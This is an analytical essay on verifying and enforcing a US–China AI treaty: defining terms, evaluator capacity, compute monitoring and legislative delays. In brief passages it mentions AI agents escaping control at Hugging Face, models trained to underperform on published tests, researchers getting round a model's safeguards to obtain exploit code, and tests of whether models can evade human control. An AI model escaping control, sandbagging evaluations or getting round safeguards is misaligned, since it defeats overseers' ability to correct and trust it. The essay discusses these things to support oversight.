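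But "deceive humans" is less concrete than the steps that nuclear treaties restrict. An inspector can measure enriched uranium by weight, but would have to judge whether the phrase covers a model that bluffs at poker, which is deceiving a human in some sense. The sponsors have a good reason to ban warning signs before a catastrophe happens, but several of the signs they list are nearly as vague as the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

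The bill would direct the US government to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide, and these would face a further difficulty over what the word means. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". If American officials followed his usage, Chinese negotiators could not be sure whether a promise about superintelligence concerned a future system or all AI.

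### "Recursive self-improvement"

Some lawmakers would rather ban one process, recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" limited to this. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban models that recursively self-improve, or that autonomously change their core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

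In the narrowest sense, self-improvement means that a model rewrites its own parameters, tests the result and repeats the process with no person involved. In the broadest sense, any developer that uses AI to write the code for its next model is already engaged in self-improvement. Anthropic's use of its Claude models falls between the two. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the company reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. People still did most of the work and presumably decided what to build. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether this is a human project with good tools or self-improvement with some human help.

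The bill bans systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research, and measuring the acceleration doesn't settle whether a system is banned either. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reasonable people could disagree about whether doubling the rate counts as greatly accelerating it.

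A broad definition would stop companies from using AI for ordinary programming, including work on safety. The drafters answer that automated research could speed up until nobody could supervise it. GovAI describes preliminary evidence that such research could compress years of progress into months or less. If that is right, waiting for an unmistakable case would be dangerous, and a definition that is somewhat too broad may be worth accepting.

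The definition would matter even more as part of a bargain. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that the United States give China equal access to the world's AI chips if China agrees to ban recursive self-improvement. China could then define the term narrowly, keep the chips and let its companies automate most of their research under light supervision. American officials would probably object, but they would have trouble explaining why American companies could do the same. Each government might sincerely prefer a narrow definition for itself and a broad one for the other.

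### Promises to keep humans in control

The commitments leaders have made are looser than any of these bills. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, should make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay on US–China cooperation, describes the statement as brief and non-binding. Even so, a country would clearly break the commitment if an AI system launched one of its nuclear missiles without anyone having decided to.

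It is hard to identify anything short of a launch that would breach the statement. An officer might have two minutes to approve an attack that an AI system recommends, based on data that only the system has had time to process. A president might decide in peacetime that a computer should fire if the capital is destroyed, so a human would have made the decision, but months earlier. A government could install a fully automatic launch system and argue that it had complied because the statement covers the decision to use a weapon, not the system itself.

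The Lima statement probably also required very little of either side. Neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision for him, so Downs and colleagues would call the commitment shallow.

A vague promise is even harder to apply when the parties never write it down together. Suppose two presidents hold talks on AI and issue no joint text. The first president tells reporters that they agreed on the need for guardrails, but doesn't name any. One of the first president's ministers says the presidents agreed that humans must take part in every military decision made with AI. The second president's government announces that both countries will keep AI under human control at all times.

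No one could breach the first president's version until someone specified the guardrails. The minister's version covers only military decisions, and "a part" could mean choosing each target or approving two hundred an hour from a computer-generated list. The second government's wording is the broadest and, read literally, the easiest to break. If a company's agents escaped again, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the country would have broken its promise to keep AI under human control, even if its government had neither ordered nor known of the escape. The second government may have meant only that states should aim for control. Without a common text, each government can hold the other to the version it prefers.

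### Could shared tests settle the meaning?

The most direct fix is for the parties to agree on a test suite and write out its conditions in full. For a hacking limit, they would need to specify the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the success rate and whether to remove the safeguards. They would also need to set a token budget, or a rule for choosing one. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require evaluators to keep raising the budget until the model stops completing harder tasks. Such a rule would probably last longer than a fixed figure, though each attempt at a week-long task could take billions of tokens.

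With a suite like this, the two evaluators in the earlier example should reach the same answer. But the score would then define the obligation, so developers would have a reason to aim just below the limit. A company could train its model to do badly on the published tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones. Keeping the tasks secret would make this harder, but then the parties would have to trust whoever held them.

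China Focus proposes that the American and Chinese AI safety bodies jointly define the essay's red lines, one of which would forbid a system to "iterate" on itself without express human approval. The essay points to commercial aviation, where engineers agreed on how to measure results before governments agreed on how to act on them. Evaluators from both countries could apply the definitions together, which would be more convincing than two national reports. But a good hacking test contains working methods of attack, which neither country's security services would want to share with the other. Joint testing may be easier to start with less sensitive abilities, such as how much AI research a model can do unaided.

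A treaty can also use a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty of this kind, in which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the larger models and could pause their development. A 2025 US bill from Senator Josh Hawley takes a similar approach. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket's unofficial summary. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a federal programme that the bill would set up, whose tests would include whether these systems could modify themselves to evade human control.

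The 10²⁶ figure now looks too high for a filter, since according to Kaplan most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not be tested. A lower figure would do little harm, because a harmless model that exceeded it would only have to take a test. Disputes about how to count the operations would matter less for the same reason. The filter would still miss small distilled models unless the treaty also let evaluators test any model that appeared to match one already restricted.

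Some ambiguity would remain because developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A treaty that banned the possession of certain capabilities could suddenly put an honest company in breach. It would be fairer to require developers to run the agreed tests at set points during training and to stop if a model passes one. A developer can tell whether it has done that, and a government can reasonably answer for it. Scholefield and colleagues also report a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to make developers provide positive evidence that their models are safe, so that a doubtful result would count against the developer. This would catch a larger number of harmless models, but companies would have little to gain from choosing weak tests.

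## Can governments see the compute and developers they would answer for?

To keep a promise that its developers will run agreed tests and stop at an agreed limit, a government has to know who they are, where they train their models and what the tests found. States would answer for what these companies do. Illegal production by private firms, for example, put China over its CFC limit. A government that can't see its AI industry may therefore break a treaty without knowing it. It could then plead incapacity, and the other parties would have to decide whether it had been unable to monitor the industry or had chosen not to.

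### From a law to a stopped training run

Most governments would first need a law, because a treaty normally binds states and not the companies inside them. They would then have to find the chips and data centres, require reports from owners and tenants, and check at least some of those reports. To enforce limits based on capability, they would need people who can test models. They would also need the power to stop a training run quickly, since a 100-day run could finish before a court held its first hearing.

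In late 2026 the main governments have parts of this.

| | Main evaluator of advanced models | Access to models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A Commerce Department centre, with security agencies | Voluntary | Export controls, used in June 2026 |
| China | None clearly in charge | Security assessments | Registration of public AI services |
| EU | AI Office | Compulsory for models on the EU market | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
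| UK | AI Security Institute | Voluntary | None for the institute |

The powers in the last column mostly concern models that a company has released or is about to release. None of these governments appears to have an established procedure for stopping a training run, which a ban on training above a compute threshold would require.

Reporting is also weak. Governments still rely on developers' own compute figures, and developers in the United States have had no general federal duty to report them since the government revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that this reporting is administratively feasible, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to deceive.

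### The United States

The main American evaluator is a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was previously the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, including a temporary loan. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that all the tasks the government has given it would cost $84 million.

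Besides money, the centre lacks stable leadership and legal backing. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). His successor resigned within months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the centre evaluate their models, but no law requires them to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute establishes the centre either, so a hostile administration could easily close it.

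In June 2026 officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, and a US senator wrote to the White House to ask about it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The government may still receive the results, but if a treaty had been in force, the other parties would have lost one of the few independent accounts of what American models can do.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed the same month, gives the leading role to the security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory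 licences. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government also has relevant skills elsewhere. Since April 2024, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons has worked with the national laboratories to test, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society calls the overall pattern an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand the models have little power over them, while those with power lack the staff to evaluate them.

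An episode in June 2026 fits that description. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes how Amazon researchers got round the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used it to write code for exploiting software flaws. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

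Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could do the same thing, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. The Commerce Department lifted the controls almost 20 days later, in return for promises that included early government access to new models. Spencer Fane's account mentions the centre's evaluators only at this later stage, when they judged Anthropic's new safeguard extremely strong.

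The United States can therefore take a model offline within hours, although it improvised the means. Export controls may not be able to stop a training run, because they apply to sharing technology with foreigners, and a company might be able to carry on training with American staff.

In September the government returned to voluntary measures. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply. A bipartisan draft law would require independent audits and transparency reports from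 the largest developers, but Congress has not passed it.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China decides which AI services may reach the public. It requires companies to register these services and developers of large language models to undergo security assessments. On paper, this gives it firmer control over releases than any American agency has. But the agency mainly regulates online content and data, and its rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public, so a company that trained a model for its own use could fall outside them.

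At least half a dozen other bodies handle parts of AI policy. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the planning commission directs investment in data centres, and the police and intelligence ministries handle cyber threats. None of them specialises in judging the risks of the most advanced models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes mistake for the equivalent of the American centre, is a network of research institutes. It has no regulatory authority and does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

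Asia Society considers the fragmentation deliberate, because Xi Jinping has balanced responsibilities among senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge of AI. This would complicate a treaty, because the foreign ministry would probably send the negotiators but can't give orders to the planning commission or the army. American and Chinese diplomats and security officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American president changed. Asia Society blames this on the lack of people with technical knowledge and authority over the models.

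Local enforcement is another weakness, because Beijing can pass a strict rule but leave its enforcement to provincial officials whose careers depend on growth. In the campaign against smog that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors, and enforcement improved only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Researchers later traced much of the illegal CFC-11 to the same two provinces. Local officials might similarly protect an AI company that brings investment and prestige to a poorer province.

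### The EU and the UK

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest legal powers of any evaluator. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the market. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, only some of whom work on the safety of advanced models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, though several governments appointed them late.

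These powers depend on a company wanting to sell in Europe. Most of the largest developers train their models in the United States or China, where European officials can't inspect the data centres. The AI Office could learn a lot about a finished model and still be unable to confirm how much compute was used to train it.

The UK is almost the reverse case. Its AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, if the American centre gets an eighth as much. That is close to what the Institute for Progress proposes for the American centre's full list of tasks. The AI Security Institute evaluates models before release, but only when developers agree. This has worked while companies find the tests useful. A treaty would need the tests most when a developer expected to fail one, but the developer would then have a reason to stop cooperating.

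### Countries that host data centres

Malaysia has attracted many large data centres, particularly in Johor. It has no leading AI developer, but under a treaty it could be responsible for what foreign companies do with the chips on its territory. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. The rule helps the government notice chips leaving the country, but provides no information about how tenants use the chips that remain.

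The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight H100s running at about half their top speed, they could perform about 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough training compute for the EU to presume that a model poses systemic risk. No chip had to cross a border, and Malaysian officials could have had a complete list of the country's chips without knowing about the training.

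A treaty would have to specify whether Malaysia, China or both are responsible for such a project. The host government can inspect the building, but the developer's home government can more easily question the company's managers. If the treaty named only one of them, companies could choose their locations to take advantage of that. If it named both without dividing the work, each might assume the other was checking.

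### Where the compute is

Outsiders know roughly how much AI compute exists, but much less about who uses it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take about three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

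OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together probably used less than half of the total. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's published figure of 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity to about 1.7 million H100s. It put Anthropic at a million or more, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic, and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google and Meta are much rougher, because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to customers.

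A government that watched only the five best-known developers would miss most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI names likely users of the compute outside those five, such as smaller language model companies and firms working on images, biology or robots, but it doesn't attempt a breakdown. It warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual work.

The uncertainty is large compared with the amount of compute that governments would need to detect under a treaty. The estimates for the two installation times differ by 4 million H100s, which is over 170 times the about 23,000 that a 100-day project of 10²⁶ operations would need.

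Governments also need to know who rents each data centre. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. An official working from last year's property records would have wrongly attributed all of it to xAI. But a government could order companies to hand over their contracts, electricity bills and customer accounts. Epoch AI had no such power, so it had to infer the totals.

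### Chips that governments have lost

Smuggled chips are harder to find because some of their paperwork is false. US prosecutions have revealed that billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips reached China illegally, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants a larger budget for export enforcement. The chips often passed through shell companies in places with little capacity to enforce the rules. At about $30,000 each, a billion dollars buys some 33,000 chips, enough for a project of 10²⁶ operations if one developer obtained them all.

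BIS has never had many people to look for them. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, but those staff also handle sanctions on Russia and every other controlled export. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the bureau had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* says that one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, and that the bureau relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008.

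The bureau is growing. It asked for $303 million for 2026 and received $235 million, and it has requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres Trade Law. The new money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*), bringing the number overseas from 25 to more than 65 (Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*). That would still be a small force for checking customers around the world, but officers wouldn't need to visit every buyer. They would probably find a good share of the diversion by concentrating on resellers with no obvious use for thousands of chips.

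### Which monitoring tools are ready?

Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or enforce AI rules. The main monitoring tools differ widely in readiness.

| Tool | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Ready |
| Electricity use | Large sites running at high power | Ready for rough detection |
| Software that recognises training | Training as opposed to other work | Ready where the cloud company cooperates |
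| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Secure counters inside chips | How many operations they performed | Needs research |

Governments could start with billing records, since cloud companies already keep them. A company could add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the government as the total approached a threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. However, a customer could split the work between several cloud companies, and a developer that uses its own data centre has no cloud bill. Governments would need to combine records from different companies and require similar records from data centre owners.

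Electricity meters cover privately owned sites as well, but their readings can't distinguish an AI model from a climate simulation. They also work much better for large projects. The 23,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 16 megawatts for the chips alone, which a utility could hardly overlook. About 230 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in the same time, but they would draw only about 160 kilowatts, which an inspector could easily miss in a building with other uses.

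Software can help to tell AI training from other computing work. In one set of tests, it identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. If training is uncommon, though, even this accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 500 are training, and the software is wrong about 5 percent of each group. It would correctly flag 475 training jobs and wrongly flag 475 other jobs. No one has systematically tested how well the software detects training that a developer has disguised.

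The most useful tool for a treaty would be a counter inside the chip that its owner can't alter. Today's performance counters are a weak substitute, because engineers designed them for finding faults and can access them through the chip's own software. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, using less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Each block could switch off essential functions when a licence expired. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. The sealed processor is easier to protect, but the design has no second safeguard if someone defeats it.

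Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, so a project started now might be ready between 2032 and 2034. Rapid growth would make the old chips less important in the meantime. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, today's chips would make up only a ninth of it after two years, though there would still be millions of them.

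Some enforcement officials doubt that the chip makers are ready. A former senior BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily (*Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement*, 2025) that features for detecting illegal use would produce many false alarms, each of which the bureau would have to investigate. He preferred paperwork, visits to buyers and better tracing of sales. These methods are available now, and somebody would have to read even a perfect on-chip counter and follow up. But the methods he preferred are better at showing where a chip is than what it has computed, so a treaty limiting training compute would eventually need both them and the chip features.

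### Unable or unwilling?

A general plea of incapacity from the United States would be hard to believe. The Institute for Progress recommends $84 million for the American centre, less than 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend on compute in 2026. President Trump's science adviser has said that the centre could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). The government also revoked a reporting rule and wrote into its new order that testing would stay voluntary. Both were choices about how much information to collect, and Chayes and Chayes suggest that a state can fairly be held to account for laws it chose not to pass.

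Some incapacity is real, however. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS lost nearly a fifth of its staff, licence reviews took months, and the agency processed about a quarter fewer licences. The backlog held up billions of dollars in exports, including the AI chip sales that the president wanted to increase. A government is unlikely to fake a weakness that obstructs its own policy. Börzel's finding that good organisation matters more than wealth for compliance with EU law seems to apply here.

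Skilled people are scarce too. Epoch AI mentions that Meta's chief executive offered enormous pay to researchers he was trying to hire, and even delivered soup to them. A public agency can't compete with that, and a larger budget wouldn't produce experienced evaluators within a year. Companies could lend staff to the government, but each person would then be checking their own employer or its competitors.

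China's case is similar. It has plenty of engineers, and its government can shut down a company overnight, so the lack of a single evaluator looks more like a choice about how to divide power than an inability to create one. Local obstruction is a better excuse, but it weakens each time the central government is warned about the problem.

The defence is most convincing for a smaller state that has recently become a host. Such a country might have one very large foreign-owned data centre and a communications ministry with a handful of technical staff. It may have no law that lets officials enter the building, and nobody who would understand the records if they did. Malaysia is richer than such a country and could probably pay for a register of chips itself. Even in the poorer country, though, officials may hold back because they fear the investor will move to a neighbouring country, and training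 courses would not remove that fear. A treaty that imposed the same duties on every host would reduce it by leaving the investor fewer places to go.

### What an oversight fund would pay for

A fund modelled on the ozone fund could cover the extra cost of oversight in countries that can't afford it. It might pay for lawyers to help draft an inspection law, then for a register of chips, secure meters and software to combine reports from different data centres. Salaries would probably be the largest continuing cost, because equipment is of little use once the people who understand it leave. The fund should not pay for data centres or faster chips, just as the ozone fund did not pay to double a refrigerator factory's capacity.

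Few hosts would need a full evaluation centre. If a minimal American centre costs $26 million a year, similar centres in 20 countries would cost over $500 million a year and compete for the same small group of specialists. The fund could instead pay existing institutes to test models on a host's behalf, or support one regional team. The host would still need enough expertise to ask for a test and understand the result.

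The main objection is that assistance could spread dangerous knowledge. Nuclear aid carried a similar risk. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. A team that learns to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon also learns which questions to ask it, and the methods for getting the most out of a model during a test work equally well for misusing it.

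The risk depends on the task. Teaching an official to count chips, read a power meter or compare a customer's bills with its declared work reveals very little about weapons, and a new host needs the most help with these tasks. The dangerous tests could stay with a few bodies that already handle secrets. The American nuclear laboratories offer a partial model. They kept their evaluations classified but worked with Anthropic on software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method behind it with other developers.

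If the tests were kept secret, countries receiving aid would have to trust a foreign institute, probably an American, British or Chinese one, to judge whether a model on their territory was safe. A host might reasonably refuse to shut down its largest investor on evidence it was not allowed to see. The parties could let a few of the host's officials obtain clearance and watch the test, which would reveal less than handing over the questions.

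## Can domestic law keep pace with AI once a treaty is signed?

An oversight fund could pay for inspectors, but they can't enter a private data centre until the country has a law that lets them in. Passing that law is one of several steps between signing a treaty and carrying it out, and together they usually take years. Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a limit on training compute can lose much of its effect before any government enforces it.

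### From signature to inspection

A government that signs a treaty normally still has to ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty takes effect only when enough states have done so. Each state then needs its own law, regulations, agency and inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful comparison because it also makes governments responsible for private industry. VERTIC, a London group that helps governments write laws to implement treaties, explains the requirements in its guide *National Implementation Measures*. After ratifying, a state must pass criminal legislation, report its measures to the treaty's organisation, and ensure that toxic chemicals anywhere under its control are used only for peaceful purposes.

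Some of these steps can overlap. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, the year before the convention took effect. But even a working system can pass on information slowly. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain declares each calendar year's activity within 90 days of the year's end, so the organisation may not learn about an activity in January until almost 15 months later. Chemical plants change slowly enough for this to work, but an AI developer could plan, train and release a model between two declarations.

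### Chemical weapons laws after 28 years

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, tracks whether members have passed a minimum set of laws required even of countries with no chemical plants to declare. By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 130 of the 193 members had passed all of these laws, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had passed some, and 27 had either passed none or not told the OPCW.

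Progress has long been slow. In 2003, when the members agreed on a plan to speed up legislation, about a third of them said their laws covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The OPCW (2021) later counted 119 members with complete legislation, and that number had risen by only 11 by 2025. At that pace, the last of the remaining 63 countries will finish around the middle of the century.

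The OPCW attributes the delays mostly to politics and organisation. Some governments have more urgent business. Elections bring in new ministers, whom officials have to persuade again, and staff leave without passing on what they know. Only a few countries say they lack the expertise to draft the law. Of the 27 countries with no reported legislation, 25 have a draft, though some drafts have been stuck for years, and Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs to start again.

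Chayes and Chayes would call many of these cases time lags or incapacity, and for the poorer countries that is often fair. More than half of the African members lack a complete set of laws, compared with 3 of the 29 in the Western group. But a government that has had a draft for years and hasn't put it to a vote lacks interest more than time. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's latest request for an update.

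In November 2019, the members approved changes to Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. This case is more relevant to AI because it tested how quickly countries could update laws they already had. The changes became binding on every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after formal notice, without ratification. Five years later, 82 members had put them into effect at home and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not reported. Even in the Western group, only 21 of 29 had confirmed finishing.

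Some of this delay depends on how a country wrote its original law. The OPCW found that some countries copy the list of chemicals into a statute, regulation or national control list, which they then have to amend when the convention's list changes. Others refer directly to the convention's list. A law that refers to the list "as amended" can stay up to date without another vote. The same technique would work for a compute threshold.

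### The AI convention and the EU AI Act

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention doesn't limit how capable AI systems may become. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan. China had not signed, and only the EU had ratified it.

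The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect three to four months after that, according to its entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. If the last ratification needed arrived in mid-January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

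The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026). It had little preparation left to do, because it intends to carry out the convention mainly through its AI Act, which was already in force when the EU signed. There was also little opposition. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

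The convention also leaves its parties considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Governments might act faster on a treaty they considered urgent, but a ban on large training runs would also require much more of them.

The AI Act has been slow in a different way. It came into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages, according to the law firm Cooley. Many of the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the national governments delayed them by passing an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days before that deadline.

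The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The compliance company Secure Privacy puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. Companies will therefore start to comply with the rules for stand-alone systems 40 months after the Act came into force.

One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets broad requirements, and standards bodies are supposed to turn them into procedures companies can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement was partly meant to ensure the standards existed before the duties applied. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says companies had worried about the August deadline for the same reason. Some national governments had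 also been late to appoint the authorities that would supervise companies.

This is close to what Chayes and Chayes mean by a time lag. A company can't follow a standard that nobody has written, and the EU moved the deadline before anyone missed it. But the German law firm SRD points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stood. The EU also did not postpone the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. These duties resemble a possible AI treaty more than the rules on hiring software do, and they took one year to start, compared with 40 months for the hiring rules. It probably helped speed things up that they cover a small number of large companies.

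### How far AI moves in two years

Two years from signature to a working law would be quick by these standards. Three measurements suggest how much AI could change in that time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons for METR at a 50 percent success rate, whereas AISI had used 80 percent. They found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for the best public models. If that rate continued for two years, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 102), to more than a year of full-time human work.

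The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. With an error of that size, time horizons would still grow between 67-fold and 170-fold over two years. The estimates of the horizons are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

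It is less clear that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, AI's performance on ordinary work would lag METR's trend by about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would give lawmakers more time.

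The trend could change in either direction. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so other abilities may be improving more slowly. But the trend could also steepen, because the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated began only in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

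The supply of chips is growing more slowly than time horizons. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023. Two more years at the recent rate would make quarterly sales about six times as large. The total stock of chips would grow at a somewhat different rate, because these figures cover only new sales.

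The third measurement matters most for a compute threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers reduce the training compute they need for a given level of capability. They combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale covering 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared large and small models from the same family, which a developer had trained in the same way. They then worked out how fast b was rising among the most capable models.

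If b rises by 0.297 in a year, the compute a developer needs to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/k). With the average k of 0.168, that factor is about 6, so each year developers need about a sixth of the compute they needed the year before.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP when governments sign a treaty would take about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP (10²⁵ / 6²) two years later. The table shows the compute needed for the same capability at other rates and delays. The last column uses the 40 months that the EU needed for stand-alone high-risk systems.

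| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the threefold rate, which is an older estimate. The ninefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' alternative method, which tracks the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones.

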